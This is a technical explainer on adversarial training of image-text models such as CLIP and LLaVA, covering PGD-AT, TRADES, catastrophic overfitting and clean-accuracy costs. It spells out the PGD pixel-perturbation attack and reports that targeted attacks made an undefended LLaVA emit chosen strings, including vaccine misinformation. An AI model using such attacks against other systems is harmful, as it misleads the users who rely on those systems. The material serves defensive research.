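# Adversarial training of multimodal models: PGD-AT, TRADES, AWP and their cost in clean accuracy

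## Adversarial perturbations and image-text models

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. A developer alters each training input to make the model fail, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers. They have since applied it to multimodal models that handle both images and text, including encoders such as CLIP, which match images with descriptions, and language models such as LLaVA, which accept images as input.

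Three versions of adversarial training are common in this literature. PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) trains the model on images altered by projected gradient descent, an attack that is rerun at every update. TRADES trains on ordinary images and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the model's weights during training as well as its inputs. These methods make models more resistant to attack, but the models usually get fewer ordinary images right, sometimes far fewer.

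An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note that very small changes to an image fool strong networks with high probability, even when the change is invisible to people and the network classified the original correctly.

Images are easy to perturb because they are effectively continuous. A model receives an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), on a scale from 0 to 255 that software usually converts to a range of 0 to 1. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 of these numbers. Each can change slightly without anyone noticing, and the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) changes smoothly as a result. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to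 find which direction to move each value.

Suppose the loss gradient has entries $g_i$ and the attacker may change each input value by at most ε. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The attacker maximizes this sum by moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each term may be tiny, but there are hundreds of thousands of them and none are negative, so they add up, whereas the terms from random noise of the same size mostly cancel.

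Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, but this hardly restricts the attacker, because a budget of 4/255 still leaves nine levels to choose from for most values. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, so an attacker on text has to search through substitutions.

### Threat models and the two accuracies

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the first part as a set of permitted images around the original. For an original image $x$ with $d$ numbers, the usual set is

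$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\, z \in [0,1]^d : \max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. It is named after the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry. The radius ε is called the perturbation budget. At ε = 4/255, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104, and every other value in the image can change by as much at the same time. Experiments on CLIP and LLaVA mostly use budgets between 1/255 and 16/255.

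The ball is a convenient but rough approximation of the set of images that look the same to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or placing a sticker in its corner moves it far outside the ball, although people would still recognize the content. Mądry and colleagues, who used the ℓ∞ ball, called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later research.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build the perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers. White-box attacks are generally stronger, and they are realistic for CLIP because OpenAI published the weights.

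Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wants, such as the class "ostrich" or, with a language model, an exact sentence.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget. A better attack might find harmful perturbations that the stated attack missed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst image in the ball, and the true figure can be much lower.

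### The PGD attack

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes the single step derived above: it adds ε times the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, with model weights $\theta$, correct label $y$ and loss $L$, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\!\left( x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

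The attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ inside the ball, by adding noise between −ε and ε to each value of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image, and keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every value by the step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the ball (the operation $\Pi$). For the ℓ∞ ball this only means clipping: any value more than ε from the original returns to the edge of the permitted range, and any value outside the 0 to 1 scale returns to that scale.
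5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations.

With ε = 4/255, α = 1/255 and ten iterations, the steps could move a pixel value by ten levels, but the projection limits the change to four. The attack increases the loss, and is called "descent" because this is equivalent to descent on the negative of the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired answer and reverses the sign of the step.

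The random start matters because the loss has many local maxima inside the ball, and a single run reaches only one. To test how much this limits the attack, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. They also used this conjecture to justify running PGD inside the training loop, a method called PGD-AT.

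Their evidence came from small images and from PGD itself, and Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can badly overestimate robustness when its step size or loss is poorly suited to the model. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when the loss stops improving fast enough, and resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Their AutoAttack suite runs APGD with two different losses, the white-box FAB attack and the query-only Square Attack, and counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

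### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, a vision encoder $f$ that turns an image into a vector (its embedding) and a text encoder $g$ that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

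The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $s_{ij} = \cos(f(x_i), g(t_j))$ be the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right].$$

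The first term measures how well the model picks the text that belongs to image $i$ from the $N$ texts, and the second measures how well it picks the image that belongs to text $i$ from the $N$ images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns during training, sets how sharply the loss separates similar scores. They initialized $\tau$ at 0.07 and capped $1/\tau$, which multiplies the similarities, at 100. At that limit, a text whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable.

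The same machinery then works as a classifier for categories that nobody trained it to classify. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a description $t_k$ for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and computes its embedding once. For a new image $x$, the probability of class $k$ among $K$ classes is a softmax over the similarities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos(f(x), g(t_j))/\tau\right)}.$$

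The predicted class is the one whose description lies closest to the image. On ImageNet, the standard test of 1,000 object categories, wording the descriptions with the template instead of using bare class names improved accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. Radford and colleagues reported 76.2% for their best model, which matched a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

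An image-text model's zero-shot classifier is mathematically an ordinary linear classifier on top of the vision encoder, with weights that come from the text encoder. PGD therefore applies without modification. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$ through the vision encoder down to the pixels. The class embeddings do not depend on the image, so the attack only has to move the image's embedding until it is closer to a wrong description than to the right one.

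### LLaVA

A multimodal language model needs more than one vector per image, since a user may ask about any part of the image. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects CLIP's vision encoder to the language model Vicuna through a projection layer. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and produces a vector $Z$ for each. The projection layer, which is a single matrix $W$ in the first version, converts these into vectors $H = WZ$ of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model receives them in one sequence with the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

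Most robustness experiments use the successor, LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and uses CLIP's largest encoder, L/14-336, which divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The result is a 24-by-24 grid, or 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). In the 7-billion-parameter version, this network widens each vector to 4,096 numbers (*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026).

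LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, only the projection is trained, on images paired with short captions (595,000 pairs for the original LLaVA, 558,000 for LLaVA-1.5), while the vision encoder and language model stay frozen. This stage trains the projection to convert visual features into a form the language model can already use. In the second stage, the projection and the language model are trained together on questions and answers about images. The original LLaVA used 158,000 such examples, which text-only GPT-4 generated from captions and object coordinates. LLaVA-1.5 used a broader mix of 665,000. The two stages of LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours in total on eight A100 GPUs.

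The vision encoder stays frozen in the second stage too. LLaVA therefore uses OpenAI's released CLIP encoder unchanged, including any weaknesses it has. A developer who wants a more robust LLaVA can start by replacing that encoder with a more robust one.

### Scores for captions and answers

Classification accuracy does not fit a model that writes sentences, so robustness studies of LLaVA use two other scores. For image captions the usual one is CIDEr, by Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, which compares a generated caption with several that people wrote for the same image. The method reduces words to their stems and lists all sequences of one to four words in each caption. It weights each sequence by how often it occurs in the caption and by how rare it is across the captions of the whole dataset, so that "bald eagle" counts for more than "on a". For each sequence length $n$,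 this gives a vector $v^n$ per caption. With candidate caption $c$ and human captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the score is

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\left(v^n(c), v^n(s_j)\right).$$

In this form the score runs from 0 to 1. CIDEr-D, the version in general use, multiplies the score by 10, and papers then report the result times 100, so good captioning models score above 100.

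Visual question answering is scored by VQA accuracy, averaged over all questions. Each question in the datasets has ten human answers, and a model's answer gets full credit if it matches at least three of them, two thirds for two matches and one third for one.

### Undefended models under attack

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested OpenAI's CLIP L/14-336 without any defence. It correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered ImageNet images, but 0% under APGD at ε = 4/255 with 100 iterations on each of two losses. The clean figure covers the full test set and the attacked figure a random sample of 1,000 images, but getting none of 1,000 right puts the true rate below about 0.3%. Robust accuracy was also 0% on each of fourteen further datasets, which ranged from sketches to satellite photographs.

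A much smaller budget does nearly as much damage. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports results for the smaller CLIP B/32 under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by a single level. Accuracy on a dataset of pet breeds fell from 87.4% to 1.0%. Of the nine datasets tested, accuracy held up best on Caltech101, a collection of common objects, where it fell from 85.7% to 14.7%. Radford and colleagues found CLIP much more robust to natural shifts in the kind of image than supervised classifiers of equal accuracy, but that robustness evidently gives no protection against a deliberate attacker.

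LLaVA, like its encoder, is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on an undefended LLaVA at 4/255, which reduced its CIDEr score on COCO captioning from 121.7 to 4.4 and its accuracy on VQAv2 question answering from 71.5% to 0.3%. They also ran targeted attacks at the same budget, using 5,000 iterations of APGD to make the model output one of six exact strings, including a false claim about vaccines and an instruction to sell one's stocks. They tried each string on ten images, and the undefended model produced it every time.

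## PGD adversarial training step by step

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss on its training images and puts no constraint on the loss a few pixel levels away from them. Mądry and colleagues replaced this objective with one that covers the whole ball around each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

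The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights θ fixed and finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which finds weights that keep even that loss low. Many earlier defences targeted particular attacks. With this objective, if the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no change within the budget can fool the model on it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

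Computing the inner maximum is NP-hard for deep networks, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Suppose a classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and is correct on an input when the weighted sum of the input's values is positive. For the input (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), this sum, called the margin, is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

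Consider a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a correctly classified input (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), which has a margin of 0.6. The strongest ℓ∞ attack moves each value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε. At ε = 0.1, the worst input is (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), and its margin of 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 is still positive, so the classification is correct. At ε = 0.2, the worst input is (0.2, 0.5, 0), and its margin of 0.6 − 0.70 = −0.10 is negative, so the classifier fails. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.6/3.5, or about 0.17.

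In general the worst-case margin is $w \cdot x - \epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Doubling all the weights doubles both terms, so it doesn't increase the budget $\epsilon$ that the classifier can withstand. To increase it, the classifier has to shift weight towards inputs that provide more margin per unit of weight. Replacing the attack with this formula turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimization, as *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* explains, but deep networks have no such formula.

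### The training loop

PGD-AT alternates between attacking the current model and updating it:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on each image, from a random start.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and take its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights, discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

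The attack has to run again at every update because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image, reasoning that the image would get a new start the next time it came up. In this basic version, the model never trains on an unaltered image. For CIFAR-10, they set ε = 8/255 and K = 7, with steps of 2/255.

### Why the gradient at the attacked image is enough

Step 3 treats the attacked image as a constant, although PGD computed it from the very weights that the update is about to change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this. Let $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ be the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

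$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The linear example shows why. The worst perturbation moves each input value against the sign of its weight, so it stays the same until some weight changes sign. At ε = 0.1, the gradient of the worst-case margin with respect to the weights is $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ = (0.3, 0.4, 0.1). This equals the attacked input, which is also the gradient that an ordinary training step would compute on that input.

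The theorem is weaker when several perturbations tie for the maximum. The worst-case loss then changes, in any direction $h$, at the rate

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

where the maximum runs over all the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues inferred that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample, in which such a step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

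Suppose two perturbations produce the same loss, and their gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). A small step of size η against the first gradient lowers the loss at the first perturbation by η but raises it at the second by 0.5η, so the maximum loss rises. A small step along (−1, −2) would lower both losses, but finding that direction requires knowing both perturbations, and PGD-AT uses only one.

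Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties are probably common, since PGD runs from different starting points end far apart with very similar losses. *Finding Actual Descent Directions* tested a method that combines several perturbations. On networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales activations using batch statistics), the method gained robustness faster than PGD-AT early in training. PGD-AT did better on the more common networks with batch normalization and ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, and theory doesn't currently explain why.

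### When the inner maximum is only approximate

PGD finds local maxima, but Danskin's theorem requires a global maximum. Mądry and colleagues answered that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. Their argument does not cover worse perturbations elsewhere in the ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that if the attack falls far short of the maximum, the gradient can send the update in the wrong direction. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves a convergence guarantee for approximate attacks, but only for those that meet a criterion for closeness to the maximum.

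PGD-AT minimizes the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can reduce this loss by making the network robust, or by changing the network so that the attack no longer finds the harmful perturbations that remain. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues include an example of each. All three rows below are for the same wide residual network, attacked at 8/255.

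| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD-AT raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The model scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training, only about four points higher, which suggests that most of the robustness was real. A narrower network lost more clean accuracy, falling from 92.7% to 79.4%, and reached 43.7% against 20-step PGD. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. These figures are from 2017 and are now mostly of historical interest, but later work has also found large gains in robust accuracy with a visible loss of clean accuracy.

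The FGSM-trained network classified more FGSM-attacked images correctly than clean ones, but it classified none correctly under PGD. The FGSM attack used in training had evidently stopped fooling the network.

### What the attack steps cost

Each PGD step takes a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. K steps therefore add K forward and backward passes to the pair that updates the weights. An update takes about K + 1 times as much compute as in ordinary training, or about eight times as much for K = 7.

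Measured times agree with this count. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that one epoch (a full pass through the training set) on CIFAR-10 took 104.9 seconds with seven PGD steps and 25.4 seconds with one. The ratio is 4.1, close to the 8/2 = 4 expected from the count.

Much of the training time in early PGD-AT was unrelated to the attack. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, the original code would take 83 hours to train a model on CIFAR-10. A learning rate that rises and then falls, combined with half-precision arithmetic, cut seven-step training to 69 minutes. These techniques also speed up ordinary training, so adversarial training still takes several times as long.

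One way to avoid it is "free" adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation builds up. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, each epoch took 13.1 seconds, but the method needed 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, while PGD-AT needed 10. Total training time was about 17.5 minutes for both.

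The extra compute matters much more for a model as large as CLIP. Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training often takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as standard training, and say this is why earlier defences of CLIP used only a short fine-tuning run.

### Single-step training and its collapse

The cheapest version sets K = 1 and trains on FGSM examples, at about twice the cost of ordinary training. The result above had made this look useless, but Wong and colleagues found that it could work if FGSM started from a random point in the ball. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts for the robust figures:

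| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Single-step training with a step of 10/255 came within five points of PGD-AT in under a fifth of the time, but with a step of 16/255 it gave no robustness. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to about zero, while the model still withstands the single-step attack used in training. Stopping just before the collapse preserves some robustness, but in the run without a random start, the resulting model had only 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy.

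Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such run. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is locally linear, meaning that the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. To measure local linearity, they computed the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss surface had become so curved that the direction FGSM computed at the image no longer reliably showed how the loss changed elsewhere in the ball.

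In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsed model is fitted to the step size of its training attack. A model trained at 8/255 did well against FGSM steps of 6/255 but much worse against steps of 2/255, even though smaller steps should be easier to withstand. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier symptom, in which the attack lowers the loss on a few training images before the model collapses.

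Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%). Wong and colleagues had thought that the random start helped by exposing the model to more varied perturbations. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed most of that variety by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball, robust accuracy stayed nearly the same (50.6% against 50.5%). Their explanation also accounts for why a random start only postpones the collapse of training, which still happened at a budget of 10/255.

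The risk of collapse depends on the budget and the dataset. Two-step PGD training also collapsed on CIFAR-10, though at larger budgets than FGSM training did. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255, but they didn't repeat those runs with several random seeds. Both budgets are also common in work on CLIP. Robust overfitting, a gradual loss of test robustness late in training, appears to be a separate problem, and adversarial weight perturbation addresses it.

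### Repairs

To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which keeps the loss close to linear by adding a penalty equal to one minus the cosine described above. It worked at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255. However, the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Judging by the number of passes, five-step PGD would take about as long.

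Later fixes try to preserve more of the savings in computation. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients at the start of the attack and at the attacked image, which training already computes. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their method, SORA, draws step sizes at random and shortens them when the loss surface becomes more curved. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with one based on another norm, and reports 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the computation of FGSM training. The same recipe with the ordinary FGSM step collapsed on one of three seeds.

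*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights rather than the attack. Pan saved the model every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Within one interval, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% robust accuracy. Pan then interpolated linearly between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but robust accuracy fell by about 70% or more. Because the training loss changes so little, minimizing it does almost nothing to move the weights back.

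The repair resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set threshold. Pan combined this with a single-step method that penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and those models averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method reached 27.15%, 0.25 points more than the multi-step reference, with about half the computation.

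That is good evidence that single-step training can match PGD-AT on small images. The evidence that Pan's method is better than its rivals is weaker, because the margins are small and the comparison figures come from a published benchmark that Pan did not rerun. The reset also fails on plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights. After the collapse in Pan's runs, the model still scored 86% robust accuracy against a three-step PGD attack, so a developer who tests with only a few attack steps can miss the failure.

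### Choices for an image-text model

Developers who adversarially train an image-text model have to choose which loss to attack, which inputs to perturb, and which weights to train. An image classifier has one obvious loss and one input, and developers usually train all its weights.

The developer first chooses which loss to attack. In CLIP, this can be the classification loss over a set of class descriptions, which requires labelled images, or the contrastive loss, which requires only captions. In a language model such as LLaVA, Wang and colleagues attack the loss on the next token of the answer. With the contrastive loss, altering one image also changes the loss on the other images' captions, so the worst perturbation of an image depends on the rest of the batch. Danskin's theorem still justifies the training if δ stands for the changes to the whole batch, provided that the attack and the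 weight update use the same loss.

Developers must also choose which modality to perturb. Most perturb only the image, because PGD needs an input that can change by small amounts. The min-max objective then covers only image changes, so a model that satisfies it perfectly could still fail when someone rewords the text.

The last choice is which weights to update. Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP usually updates the vision encoder, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). Wang and colleagues kept the text encoder frozen during adversarial pre-training, so the vision encoder learned to match fixed text embeddings. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to CLIP's existing weights.

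Freezing weights reduces the compute needed for the weight update but saves little in the attack, because the gradient still has to pass through every layer between the loss and the pixels. If the attack targets LLaVA's next-token loss, each PGD step runs forward and backward through the entire language model, even when its weights are frozen. An attack on the vision encoder's output doesn't need to run the language model.

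## TRADES and penalties for changed predictions

PGD-AT in its basic form trains only on attacked images, so its loss doesn't directly reward correct answers on the originals. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss has one term for classifying the unaltered image correctly and a second, weighted term for keeping the prediction the same under attack. Researchers who adapted TRADES to CLIP have mostly kept the penalty for changed predictions but altered what the prediction under attack has to match.

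### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it was already wrong on the unaltered image, or it was right and some permitted change makes it wrong. These cases don't overlap, so the robust error is exactly their sum:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its prediction changes.

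In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD-AT raised the natural error from 4.8% with ordinary training to 12.7%, but cut the boundary error under 20-step PGD from 91.7% to 41.5%.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between two classes at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input is within ε of a switch. A classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust, with no boundary error, but it has learned nothing and its natural error is 50%. Real photographs of cats and dogs aren't packed together like this, so the example shows only that a conflict is possible.

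### From error counts to a trainable loss

Training can't minimize these errors directly, because a count of mistakes changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace each part with a smooth upper bound. They work with two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction. Their surrogate loss φ, such as the logistic loss, must be nonnegative and at least 1 at zero.

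For the natural error they use the ordinary loss $\phi(f(x)\,y)$, which existing theory already links to the error count. For the boundary error they use

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)\,f(x')}{\lambda}\right).$$

If an image lies within ε of the decision boundary, some permitted $x'$ has a score of zero, where the expression equals φ(0), which is at least 1. Every image that counts towards the boundary error therefore contributes at least 1 to the average, and no image contributes less than 0, so the average is at least as large as the boundary error. This holds for any positive λ.

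Zhang and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. To check the bound, they trained a network to tell handwritten ones from threes and found that the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. This is weak support, because the network withstood the attack on more than 99% of the images and both sides were close to zero anyway.

The boundary term doesn't contain the label $y$. It compares the model's prediction on the attacked image with its prediction on the original, and this carries over to the version for many classes:

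$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far the probability distribution $q$ is from the distribution $p$. It is zero when they are equal and grows large when $q$ assigns little probability to an outcome that is likely under $p$.

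Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ and use cross-entropy in the second term. Later work, such as *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), uses β and KL divergence. With the clean prediction as the target, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. That entropy does not depend on $x'$, so both versions lead to the same attack. Zhang and colleagues describe the multiclass version as a heuristic, so their proof supports the design of this loss but does not apply to it.

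### The algorithm

One TRADES update runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute the model's predictions on the unaltered images.
2. Start each attacked image at the original plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level.
3. Run K steps of PGD on the KL term.
4. Compute the label loss on the unaltered image, add β times the KL term at the attacked image, and update the weights with the gradient of the sum.

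The noise in step 2 is necessary because the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the original image. The gradient there is also zero, so without the noise PGD would never leave the starting point.

The attack in step 3 maximizes the change in the prediction and does not use the label. When the model classifies an image correctly, this is usually much the same as attacking the label loss. When the model is wrong, PGD-AT pushes the image further from the correct answer, whereas TRADES pushes it away from the model's current answer, possibly towards the correct one. The KL term then trains the model to keep its wrong prediction, and only the label loss counteracts this. Because the KL term does not need labels, it can also use unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

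TRADES takes about as much compute as PGD-AT. Its weight update processes the unaltered image as well as the attacked one, so an update takes roughly K + 2 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with K + 1 for PGD-AT.

In step 4, the gradient passes through both predictions, so training can reduce the penalty by making the attacked prediction more like the clean one or by making the clean prediction less confident.

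### Two models with the same attacked prediction

Take one image and two classes. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 on the attacked image. Model B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models are right both times. PGD-AT uses only the attacked prediction, so its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 for both. (For simplicity, assume that the same attacked image is the worst one for every loss.) The TRADES loss separates them:

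| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss on the clean image | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| KL term | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| TRADES loss at β = 1 | 0.332 | 0.378 |
| TRADES loss at β = 6 | 1.463 | 0.486 |

Model A has the lower loss at β = 1 and Model B at β = 6. Model B's label loss is 0.251 higher, but its KL term, which is multiplied by β, is 0.205 lower, so the two losses are equal near β = 1.23. Above that value, Model B has the lower loss, although it is less confident about the unaltered image and no more robust.

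A model that gives each class a probability of 0.5 for every image has predictions that never change, so its loss is 0.693 at every β. This is lower than Model A's loss when β exceeds about 2.6, and lower than Model B's when β exceeds about 15.6.

Lower confidence doesn't reduce accuracy on this image, since 0.7 still picks the right class. But a network can't adjust its confidence separately for every image, so a general push towards flatter predictions can make it misclassify images it only just got right before. A larger β strengthens this push.

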